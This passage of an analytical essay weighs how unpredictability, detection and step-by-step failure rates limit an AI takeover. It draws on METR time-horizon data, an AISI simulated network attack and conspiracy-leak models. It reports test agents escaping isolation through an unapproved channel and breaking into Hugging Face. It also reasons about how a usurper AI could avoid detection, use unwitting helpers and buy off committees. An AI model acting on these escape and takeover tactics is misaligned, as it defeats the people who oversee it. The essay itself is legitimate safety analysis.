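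The original argument holds up best here. A long plan might contain dozens of steps that a patient usurper can repeat until they work, and two or three at which noise can still ruin the plan. For a defender, the number of steps a takeover needs therefore matters less than the number a usurper can fail at unnoticed. Better monitoring raises d at every step, and in the 20-step example, raising it from 1% to 10% cuts the usurper's chance of success from 82% to 15%. The usurper will look for plans without open confrontation, such as waiting for people to hand over control voluntarily.

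### How secrets leak

Retries take years and spare routes usually take helpers, and a secret is harder to keep the longer it has to last and the more people know it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of this to test claims such as the idea that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a probability r of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. One leak exposes the conspiracy. The chance of exposure within t years is then

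L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N.

To estimate r, Grimes took three exposed conspiracies and assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The first was PRISM, the US National Security Agency (NSA) programme of mass internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left African-American men with syphilis untreated even after penicillin had become a cure. The third was the FBI laboratory's use of unsound forensic tests.

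| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest rate, which favors conspirators most. At that rate, up to 2,521 people can keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. The limit falls to 1,257 people for ten years and 251 for fifty years. A Moon-landing hoax that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

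By these numbers, exposure is a serious risk for anyone who needs a whole industry to keep quiet, but much less so for a small group of plotters. At the same rate, 100 people have a 0.2% chance of exposure in five years. At the FBI rate the chance is 11%, and it rises to 38% if retries and spare routes double both the number of people and the number of years.

A comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), pointed out an error in how the model handles conspiracies whose members gradually die off. On some of the curves, the chance that the secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for these cases. The correction doesn't affect the figures above, because they all assume a constant number of conspirators.

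The estimates of r are a more serious weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that they rest on only three data points and that the number of people in each is guesswork. Counting 30,000 people for PRISM treats everyone at the NSA as a conspirator, including janitors. If only 300 people knew, the same calculation gives a leak rate a hundred times higher, and the limit for a five-year secret falls from 2,521 people to about 25.

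Other errors push the estimate in the opposite direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are discovered conspiracies, and nobody knows how many remain hidden. If there are many, the true leak rate is lower than the sample suggests. Grimes accepts that this bias may exist but thinks his generous headcounts outweigh it. He may be right, but three cases are too few to tell. Hagen also quotes M Dentith's objection that the people who exposed these conspiracies were not conspirators. Snowden, for example, discovered the surveillance and reported it. Hagen replies that they were at least insiders at the institutions involved, but agrees that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many of its employees could find out.

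The formula also uses φ as a rate per year, although φ is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so no conspiracy of any size can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the model again with a rate per week. A plot involving all 886,640 employees of a list of drug companies then had a 95% chance of exposure within 45 weeks. Reaching that chance at the equivalent yearly rate would take about 160 weeks. The choice of unit makes almost no difference to the figures for plots of a few hundred people.

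Exposure also doesn't always mean failure for a usurper. Hagen notes that many conspiracies need to stay secret only until they have achieved their aim. People can also work for a conspiracy without knowing it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, whoever mixes the proteins doesn't need to know what they are for. If an AI recruited only people like this, N, the number of people who could leak the plan, might be close to zero.

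It would still leave traces in payments, deliveries and computer logs. The model excludes discovery by outsiders, so it doesn't estimate how likely anyone would be to notice them. Even if people did notice, that might not be enough to stop it. The Tuskegee researchers published their findings in medical journals, yet the study continued for about 25 years after penicillin should have ended it.

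## How AI agents fare on long chains of steps

The arithmetic so far depends on how often a step fails for a very able usurper. Nobody can measure this for takeovers. The nearest substitute is the record of AI agents on long pieces of ordinary work. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task by itself until it finishes or gives up.

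METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gave agents and skilled people the same software and reasoning tasks and timed the people. The agents solved nearly all the tasks that took people a few minutes, but few of those that took many hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) attributes this less to missing skills than to trouble stringing many actions together, which is what we would expect if a chain of n steps, each with probability p of success, succeeds with probability p^n.

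METR summarises each agent by its 50% time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent has an even chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time a human needs.

### A half-life for AI agents

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, why can't it do a sixteen-hour task, which is only one eight-hour task after another? The philosopher Toby Ord put this question to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time, however far it has already got. In other words, its hazard rate is constant. If H is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

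S(t) = 2^(−t/H).

The horizon is then a half-life. The agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks one horizon long, 25% at two horizons and 6% at four. The best model in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes, which implies about a 1.2% chance of failure per minute of human work.

This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, so there is no need to decide how large a step is. The predicted success rate is the same whether an hour of work counts as one step or as six ten-minute steps.

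The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given how noisy the data were. He judged that the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them means failing the task, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes.

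The human results didn't fit a constant hazard rate. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they should have completed about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

### Hazard rates that fall

Hamilton (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients survive or machine parts last. It has one more parameter, k, which allows the hazard rate to change:

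S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's model. If k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He wrote that a statistical model with an extra parameter will always fit better, but that finding k significantly below 1 for every AI model had convinced him. He estimates that k is about 0.6 for the typical agent.

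| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Sixteen times | 0.002% | 2.6% | 14% |

This is a large improvement for a usurper with a long plan. On a task sixteen times as long as its horizon, an agent with k = 0.6 succeeds more than a thousand times as often as Ord's first model predicted. But the same change makes the agent less reliable on short tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon should be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 14 minutes if k is 1, but only up to 50 seconds if k is 0.6. This hurts a plan made of many small steps that must all go right, even if each step is much shorter than the agent's horizon.

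Neither Hamilton nor Ord regards the Weibull curve as established. Hamilton compared it with METR's curve on 14 language models, and each curve fit seven of them better. The curves are nearly identical in the middle range but differ greatly at the extremes. Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve implies. Nobody has enough data on very short or very long tasks to choose between them.

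### Why the hazard might fall

Hamilton thinks the hazard falls because agents overcome problems as they go. An agent that has spent an hour on a program has learned how the code is organised, found out which commands work, and perhaps repaired its early mistakes. If so, any single long plan gets safer as it proceeds.

Ord had raised a rival explanation in a footnote to his first paper, that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human time. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of four hours, the other half have one of 15 minutes, and the hazard is constant within each task. The agent then completes 45% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, it would complete only 4% of four-hour tasks, but it actually completes 25%, nearly all of them from the easy half. Anyone who looked only at the totals would conclude that the agent fails less often the longer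 it works, although this is true of no individual task. The able and weak usurpers discussed earlier produced the same illusion.

It is hard to separate the two explanations using METR's scores, because they measure success on tasks of different lengths and don't record when an agent fails during a task. Hamilton also warns that how long a task takes people and how difficult it is are nearly the same thing in these data. A task that takes people eight hours may have more steps than a one-hour task, or harder ones.

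Figures from real work suggest that differences between tasks matter a good deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's researchers use agents, estimates that in October agents succeeded by themselves at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant hazard would give them a success rate of 0.46², or 21%. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and a constant hazard would have given 5% for the longer tasks. So the hazard appears to fall here too. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Given such large differences, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce much of the pattern even if agents never recovered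 from errors.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between how long a task takes a human and how difficult it is for an AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk of failure per minute, under which an agent with a one-hour half-life should complete 98% of 2-minute tasks but only 71% of 30-minute ones.

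For the argument from noise, which explanation is right matters more than the exact value of k. If agents recover from errors, a long plan is less fragile than p^n implies. If tasks differ in difficulty, p^n may still hold within any one plan, but a usurper can choose an easy plan, though nobody knows whether a takeover would be an easy task or a hard one.

### The latest horizons

By the summer of 2026, the newest model with a published figure on METR's chart was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, and METR warned that the existing tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. GPT-4, released three years earlier, had a horizon of about four minutes. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates of the doubling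 time are closer to four months.

These measurements are rough. METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Even after METR added more long tasks, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examined how errors in the human times affect the results. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

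*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, extends the measurements to public models' ability to speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities still grow exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A usurper deciding which general to approach first would be doing work that needs judgement.

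The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the horizons badly overstate what agents can do outside tests. His article *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the companies' own data to calculate the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time, which is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours. Naam's figure for OpenAI already allows for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for broken tools.

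Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and his comparison is probably the best evidence that an unpredictable environment greatly reduces agents' performance. METR's tasks take place in prepared computer environments where no colleague changes the specification halfway through. But some of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, and a specialist who already knows the code can be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a longer task on METR's scale than on OpenAI's. Companies also don't pick tasks at random, which could also affect the comparison.

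Most of these failures must have come from lack of skill rather than noise, because newer agents fail much less often on the same METR tasks that agents attempted in 2024, and the tasks are no less random now. Hamilton found that better models have a lower hazard throughout a task, while k shows no clear relation to size or ability. Presumably no amount of skill can remove every failure, but METR's results do not yet show that limit. OpenAI's agents also doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, in an environment with all the mess that Naam describes.

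### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a test closer to what a usurper would do. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a newer version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

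If every step had the same chance of success and one failure ended the run, these results would correspond to

0.3^(1/32) ≈ 96.3% and 0.6^(1/32) ≈ 98.4%

per step. A fall in the failure rate from 3.7% to 1.6% per step would thus be enough to double the success of the whole attack.

These rates are only an illustration. With so few runs, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The steps also differ in difficulty. The average run in April completed 22 steps, but it would have completed about 18 if every step had a 96.3% chance of success. Runs failed later than expected, presumably because some of the later steps were much harder than the early ones.

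A failed step also doesn't end a run. An agent that guesses a password wrong can keep guessing until it reaches the limit on how much text it may process. The 96.3% is therefore the chance of *eventually* getting past a step, which is q in the retry formula. The chance of success on a single try could be far lower.

AISI's network had no active defenders. Nobody watched the logs or disconnected a machine that behaved strangely, and actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company had no consequences for the agent. Almost no failure in the test was therefore terminal. If real defenders had a 2% chance at each step of noticing the intruder and locking it out, the newer model's success rate would fall from 60% to about 31%. With a 5% chance, it would fall to 12%. Real companies may do better or worse than that, and AISI's result probably applies best to small, poorly defended networks.

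### Errors that lead to more errors

The retry formula assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that this is false for many language models. Sinha and colleagues gave models the very simple task of looking up numbers in a list and keeping a running total. The models received the plan and all the facts they needed, so they could fail only at carrying out the plan. Even models that were almost perfect on the first step became less accurate in later steps.

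The length of the transcript might explain this by itself, since models can lose track of material far back in a text. To check, the researchers edited the transcript to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at the same later step. The more errors the transcript contained, the more errors the model made. This also happened with larger models, but not with models trained to reason at length before answering, some of which could carry out far more steps in one go.

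For the models affected, the hazard rises after a mistake, which is the opposite of what Hamilton's k suggests. Both findings can be right, because Sinha and colleagues followed models through a single repetitive task, whereas Hamilton compared different tasks. A program crash also alerts an agent to its mistake, unlike a wrong running total.

The same paper explains why small gains in accuracy can matter so much. If each step succeeds with probability p, an agent has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps in a row. This gives the earlier figure of 69 steps for an agent that is 99% accurate, and 693 for one that is 99.9% accurate. The second agent would score only slightly higher on a test of single steps, but it can carry out a plan ten times as long with the same chance of success.

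### A million steps without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) got much further by changing how the agents worked. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). A model that gets 99.8% of moves right would, on average, make its first mistake after about 500 moves.

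The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of a small language model. Each copy saw only the current position, the previous move and the strategy to follow, so no copy could pick up bad habits from earlier errors. Several copies proposed the same move, and the system accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. (This k is a number of votes and has nothing to do with Hamilton's.)

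Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and that all wrong votes agree with one another, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Now turn every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contained k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This ratio is the same for every pair of sequences, however long they are, and voting always ends sooner or later. The right answer therefore wins with probability

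p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 99.8%, one vote per move gives essentially no chance of completing a million moves. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to 1.5%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99%. Since nearly all votes agree, a lead of three takes only slightly more than three votes per move on average. The researchers used a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error.

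The improvement is so steep because the formula treats the votes as independent. Suppose that in one position in 100,000, the model votes wrongly 60% of the time. The puzzle would contain about ten such positions, and voting with a required lead of three would get each one right only 23% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is less than one in a million. Requiring a larger lead lowers that chance further, because it makes the more common answer more likely to win, and in these positions the more common answer is wrong. Meyerson and colleagues tried to limit shared mistakes by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, which they took as signs that the model was confused.

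The puzzle also differs from most plans in that every position has one right move, and a computer can instantly check whether two copies have proposed the same one. Five drafts of a letter to a wavering official will all be different, so nobody can choose among them by majority vote, or check which would work without sending it. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the agents never had to work out what the million steps should be.

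A very long chain is thus no obstacle in itself if a planner can divide it into small steps and check each one before acting on it. Much of a usurper's software work may allow this, but most of the work of persuading people will not. Voting also can't help a planner foresee a storm or a change of guard.

### Many agents at once

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, but they did not try to seize power. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

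With so many agents, even a method that usually fails may be good enough. If each of 700 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one would succeed is 97%. The agents were not independent, because they shared a developer and a message board. But sharing can also help an attacker, because all the agents can use what one discovers, so the group needs to succeed at each step only once.

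The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Detection came too late to prevent the break-in, but soon enough to threaten any plan that needed months. The agents' messages also gave investigators a detailed record of what the agents had done, a drawback of coordination that a group of usurpers would share.

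The defenders changed their behaviour afterwards, much as titotal expected after a failed rebellion. OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and that growth sped up significantly after the incident. An agent that tried the same thing in October would have faced different conditions than in July. Benchmark scores don't account for this change, because METR and AISI keep each test the same so that they can compare models.

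### Irreversible steps and plans that take months

Most tests also let agents recover from mistakes. An agent that breaks a program can usually repair it and run it again, and METR scores only the final result. But an agent cannot undo wiring money to an informer or revealing itself to the wrong official. Tests could include irreversible steps, for instance by ending a run at the first action that triggers an alarm. Until they do, a long time horizon shows mainly that an agent can reach a goal when it can fix most of its mistakes.

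The other gap is length. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, more than ten times a 16-hour horizon. For a task that long, the predicted chance of success depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. The prediction is 0.07% with a constant hazard, 6% with k = 0.6, and 19% if agents had the human value of 0.37. If the horizon doubles every four months for another year, it reaches 128 hours, and the predictions become 40%, 44% and 47%. A year of progress at the recent pace would change the prediction much more than settling the dispute between Ord's first model and Hamilton's.

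That forecast assumes that progress on tasks a computer can score will carry over to other kinds of work that take months. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A usurper may not learn for months whether a new ally is loyal, and has few chances to practise.

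## Whether unpredictability costs the planner more than the defender

Defenders, like usurpers, may wait months to learn whether an ally is loyal, so unpredictability protects defenders only if it hinders the usurper more. One reason to expect this is that a superhuman AI's main advantage is its ability to think, which helps less when nobody can see far ahead.

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make this case in detail in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AI to outperform people at engineering, hacking and much else. They also accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI able to plan over years, but they doubt its long-term plans would be much better than ours. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A ten-year company strategy is long-term,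 because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

Defenders will have AI too, so Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. Both have superb engineers, so the all-AI firm wins easily only if an AI is far better than a person at choosing strategy.

### Where better forecasting helps

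In the simple chaotic rule described earlier, a million times more precision extended useful forecasts from 49 steps to 74. A usurper with the more precise instrument would have an advantage only from step 50 to step 74, because both sides can forecast the earlier steps and neither can forecast the later ones.

Barak and Edelman expect that in most complex systems, forecasting errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, until the best model does no better than a rule of thumb. Their main example is the weather, where heavy computer simulation is most useful from days to weeks ahead and simpler methods catch up after that. They think economic forecasting is similar. Heninger and Johnson note that short-range weather forecasts have improved roughly linearly, and guess that this took exponentially more computing power because the problem gets exponentially harder. If so, an AI with vastly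 more computing power might forecast a few days further ahead, but not years.

How far ahead a planner can forecast depends on the system. AI Impacts compares systems by their Lyapunov time, roughly the time in which a small error grows 2.7-fold. This is typically under a second for chaos in neurons and probably at least 100,000 years for the churning of the Earth's mantle. A ten-year plan could therefore depend on things that are easy to forecast, such as how many people will reach retirement age.

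Some advantages also accumulate instead of fading. One forum critic of Barak and Edelman objects that wealth and technology, unlike the weather, do not keep returning to an average. A small edge in prediction can therefore add up if the planner uses it often. An AI that is right on 51% of even-money bets has about a 98% chance of being ahead after 10,000 of them. After ten bets, its chance of being ahead is only 40%, compared with 38% for someone guessing at random. Short-range forecasting offers thousands of chances to use such an edge, but a takeover may involve only a handful of strategic decisions. A usurper might do best to use its forecasting ability to build wealth and keep its overall strategy simple.

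Barak and Edelman also doubt that a company would follow an AI's strategy blindly. In chess, a program may sacrifice its queen for a reason that can't be explained more briefly than by an enormous tree of moves and replies. An AI adviser could justify selling a product at a loss by the market share it would bring, but an AI chief executive whose strategy had no such short explanation could only ask the board to trust it. This is an obstacle for an AI that needs permission, but less of one for a usurper that hides its plan and gives each helper a small job that makes sense by itself.

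Long-term planning is also hard to train. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. Only 0.7% of its attempts at a 500-step task will reach the reward. An AI learning a game can return to an earlier position and try again, but one learning to run a company can't go back a year. Barak and Edelman also wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had succeeded in little besides games. This is no longer true, since it has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. But even a 16-hour programming task is short-term in their sense if a computer can check the answer.

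### What the Swedish scores can show

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use cognitive tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. They take the average scores for each occupation from data that Dal Bó and colleagues had published.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
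| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Politicians and chief executives, whose decisions play out over years, score lower than doctors and lawyers. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean, but they plainly don't.

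Doctors don't come close to that level either, yet few people would conclude that reasoning ability matters little in medicine. The differences are also small. Chief executives of large companies score only a tenth of a point below lawyers. Among chief executives, the average rises with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, whereas the argument predicts a fall, since larger firms presumably involve more people and longer plans.

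AI Impacts suggests that the jobs may differ in which other traits they require. If firms have to trade intelligence against charisma, they will hire chief executives who are not the cleverest candidates, even if more intelligence would always help. To illustrate the possible size of this effect, suppose a job depends equally on ten independent traits, including reasoning ability, and employers hire the best 1% of people overall. Those they hire will average about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean in reasoning, almost exactly the figure for chief executives of large companies. With five traits, the average would be 1.19, almost exactly the figure for doctors.

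In this example, time horizons play no part and every extra unit of reasoning ability helps as much as the last. An AI that was average in nine of the ten traits and eight standard deviations above the mean in reasoning would do the job better than 99% of people. Barak and Edelman would reply that returns diminish long before that point. They may be right, but these averages are consistent with both views.

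A better test would compare how well leaders with different scores perform. Barak and Edelman touch on this in a footnote, doubting that companies miss out on cleverer chief executives when companies pay so much for them. Large firms paid their chief executives about three times what doctors earned, which suggests that companies value something these executives have but doesn't show what it is. Data on Swedish men also can't show what happens far above the human range.

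### How much of the gap remains

AI Impacts agrees with the argument that extra intelligence helps less when a system becomes too unpredictable, but denies that the task gets easier. Good rules of thumb are hard to find, and somebody has to know when to use them. The gap between a superintelligence and people with AI tools may therefore be smaller than many expect, but the argument does not show that it is close to zero. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and there the gap could be very large.

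The LessWrong reply that replaced "superintelligence" with "humans" also applies here. People built global companies and went to the Moon without being able to forecast the weather a month ahead. To show that an AI could not go much further, one would need evidence that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Barak and Edelman do not provide it, and continuing scientific progress makes the claim hard to believe.

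Persuasion might be one area where a superintelligence could do little better than people. It might hope to simulate a person, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the one that worked best. AI Impacts thinks this would fail for any behaviour that depends on chaotic activity in the brain, because the simulation would stop matching the person within about a second. The AI would then have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave, which people already use on each other. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical, and invite the reader to try persuading a dog to give up a bone. But dogs are an odd example, because people use fences, food and training to control where nearly all pet dogs live, what they eat and whether they breed, and hardly ever need to predict what a particular dog will do in the next minute.

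Other forum critics of Barak and Edelman object that a takeover need not involve any long-range prediction. They argue that an AI with no advantage in elaborate long-term plans would choose a plan made of steps it does better than people. It might break into computers, spread copies of itself, earn money and hire people, seeing the result of each step before choosing the next. A commenter on the essay's original blog page adds that Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every strategy that beats people, because an AI needs only one.

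This objection is harder for them to answer because they expect AI to make its largest gains in short-term work, which includes hacking. They reply that defenders will have equally good short-term AI and can use it to find and repair weaknesses first. But that defence depends on the tools being reliable and loyal. If the defenders' tools are copies of the usurper, or share a flaw with it, one fault could both disable the defence and start the attack.

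### Small pushes and frequent corrections

Pinball illustrates the difference between predicting a system and controlling it. In the idealised game, an error in aim grows about fivefold at each bounce, so nobody can predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces. A commenter under Heninger and Johnson's post points out that expert players keep the ball where they can still control it and avoid the most chaotic parts of the table. People handle the weather in the same way, by building roofs and carrying umbrellas that work whether or not anyone forecast the rain.

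Another commenter calls chaotic systems steerable, because the sensitivity that ruins forecasts also lets a tiny push have a large effect. In the pinball example, a push that moves the ball by 50 millionths of a millimetre shifts it by about 2 cm eight bounces later, since the shift grows fivefold at each bounce and 5^8 is roughly 390,000. But to choose the right push, the player must know the ball's position at least that precisely, because an error of the same size would also grow to 2 cm and hide the effect. For the same shift after sixteen bounces, both the push and the measurement error would have to be far smaller than an atom. According to the same thread, no agent can control a system further ahead than it can predict it.

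Somebody who watches the ball can do much better. If a defender can measure the ball's position to within 0.1 mm and puts it back on course after every bounce, the error never exceeds 0.5 mm. If the defender corrects it only after every fourth bounce, the error reaches more than 6 cm, which is wider than the gap between the disks. Keeping the error within 0.5 mm with so few corrections would require a measurement 125 times as precise.

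Quick reactions can therefore replace a great deal of foresight, which supports the earlier point about frequent correction. The commenter who made that point adds that defenders can also make themselves unpredictable by basing decisions on a source of randomness that the attacker cannot influence. This deliberate noise protects the defender. If a guard checks one of ten doors each night on a fixed rota, anyone who learns the rota can safely use the other nine. If the guard instead picks the door by rolling a ten-sided die, an intruder has a 10% chance of being caught each night, however intelligent they are, and only a 12% chance of going twenty nights without being caught.

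The same commenter also argues that a fluid or a person is much harder to steer towards a complicated goal if the planner cannot keep checking and pushing again. Someone in daily contact with a manipulator may drift steadily towards whatever the manipulator wants. If that influence needs constant adjustment because people's minds are chaotic, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to undo it. The person who suggested the retreat considered this a big "if", and was replying to someone who had called people very easy to manipulate. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather. People can partly control it, for instance by seeding clouds, but only by adjusting what they do every day.

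Some unstable systems can be kept stable with almost no monitoring. A pendulum balanced upside down falls at the slightest touch, but it stays up if a motor vibrates its pivot up and down fast enough, even though nothing measures the pendulum's motion. A usurper might likewise make an unstable situation predictable instead of learning to predict it, for example by paying every member of a committee so that nobody's mood affects the vote. This costs more and leaves more witnesses than persuading the one member whose vote will be decisive, but it requires much less foresight.

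### A simulation with useless options

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, approaches the question through a computer model. The paper concerns fast takeovers, in which each stage takes anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes them as a chain of six conditions:

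1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or it does not.
3. If it does not, it acquires that knowledge quickly.
4. It quickly turns the knowledge into control of something that can cause a catastrophe.
5. Knowledge and control together make it able to cause one.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

Luuk gives no probabilities for these conditions. Multiplying estimates for them would not give the total risk either. Together, the conditions are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but an agent could also succeed slowly or cause a disaster by accident. The fifth condition adds little uncertainty, since Luuk assumes it follows as soon as the agent has enough knowledge and control.

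The simulation concerns how much intelligence speeds up the search for knowledge. An agent has a pool of hypotheses, some of which would improve its position if it tested them. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the pool is useful, its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is

π = β + (1 − β)r.

A useful pick takes 1/π tests on average, so a superintelligent agent's speed-up over a regular one is the ratio of their values of π. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for the regular agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. The superintelligent agent is then 1.7 times as fast if half the hypotheses are useful, and 6.2 times as fast if one in twenty is. As useful hypotheses become very rare, the ratio approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9.

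That ceiling depends only on the values of β, not on how hard the task is, and nobody has measured β for people or AI systems. If β for people were 0.5, the ceiling would be 1.8. If it were 0.009, a value Luuk also tests, the ceiling would be 100.

In the full simulation, some hypotheses become testable only after an agent has confirmed others. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how long the agents took to find every improvement they could reach.

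| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Same, with three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital research, little initial knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Same, with authorization delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |

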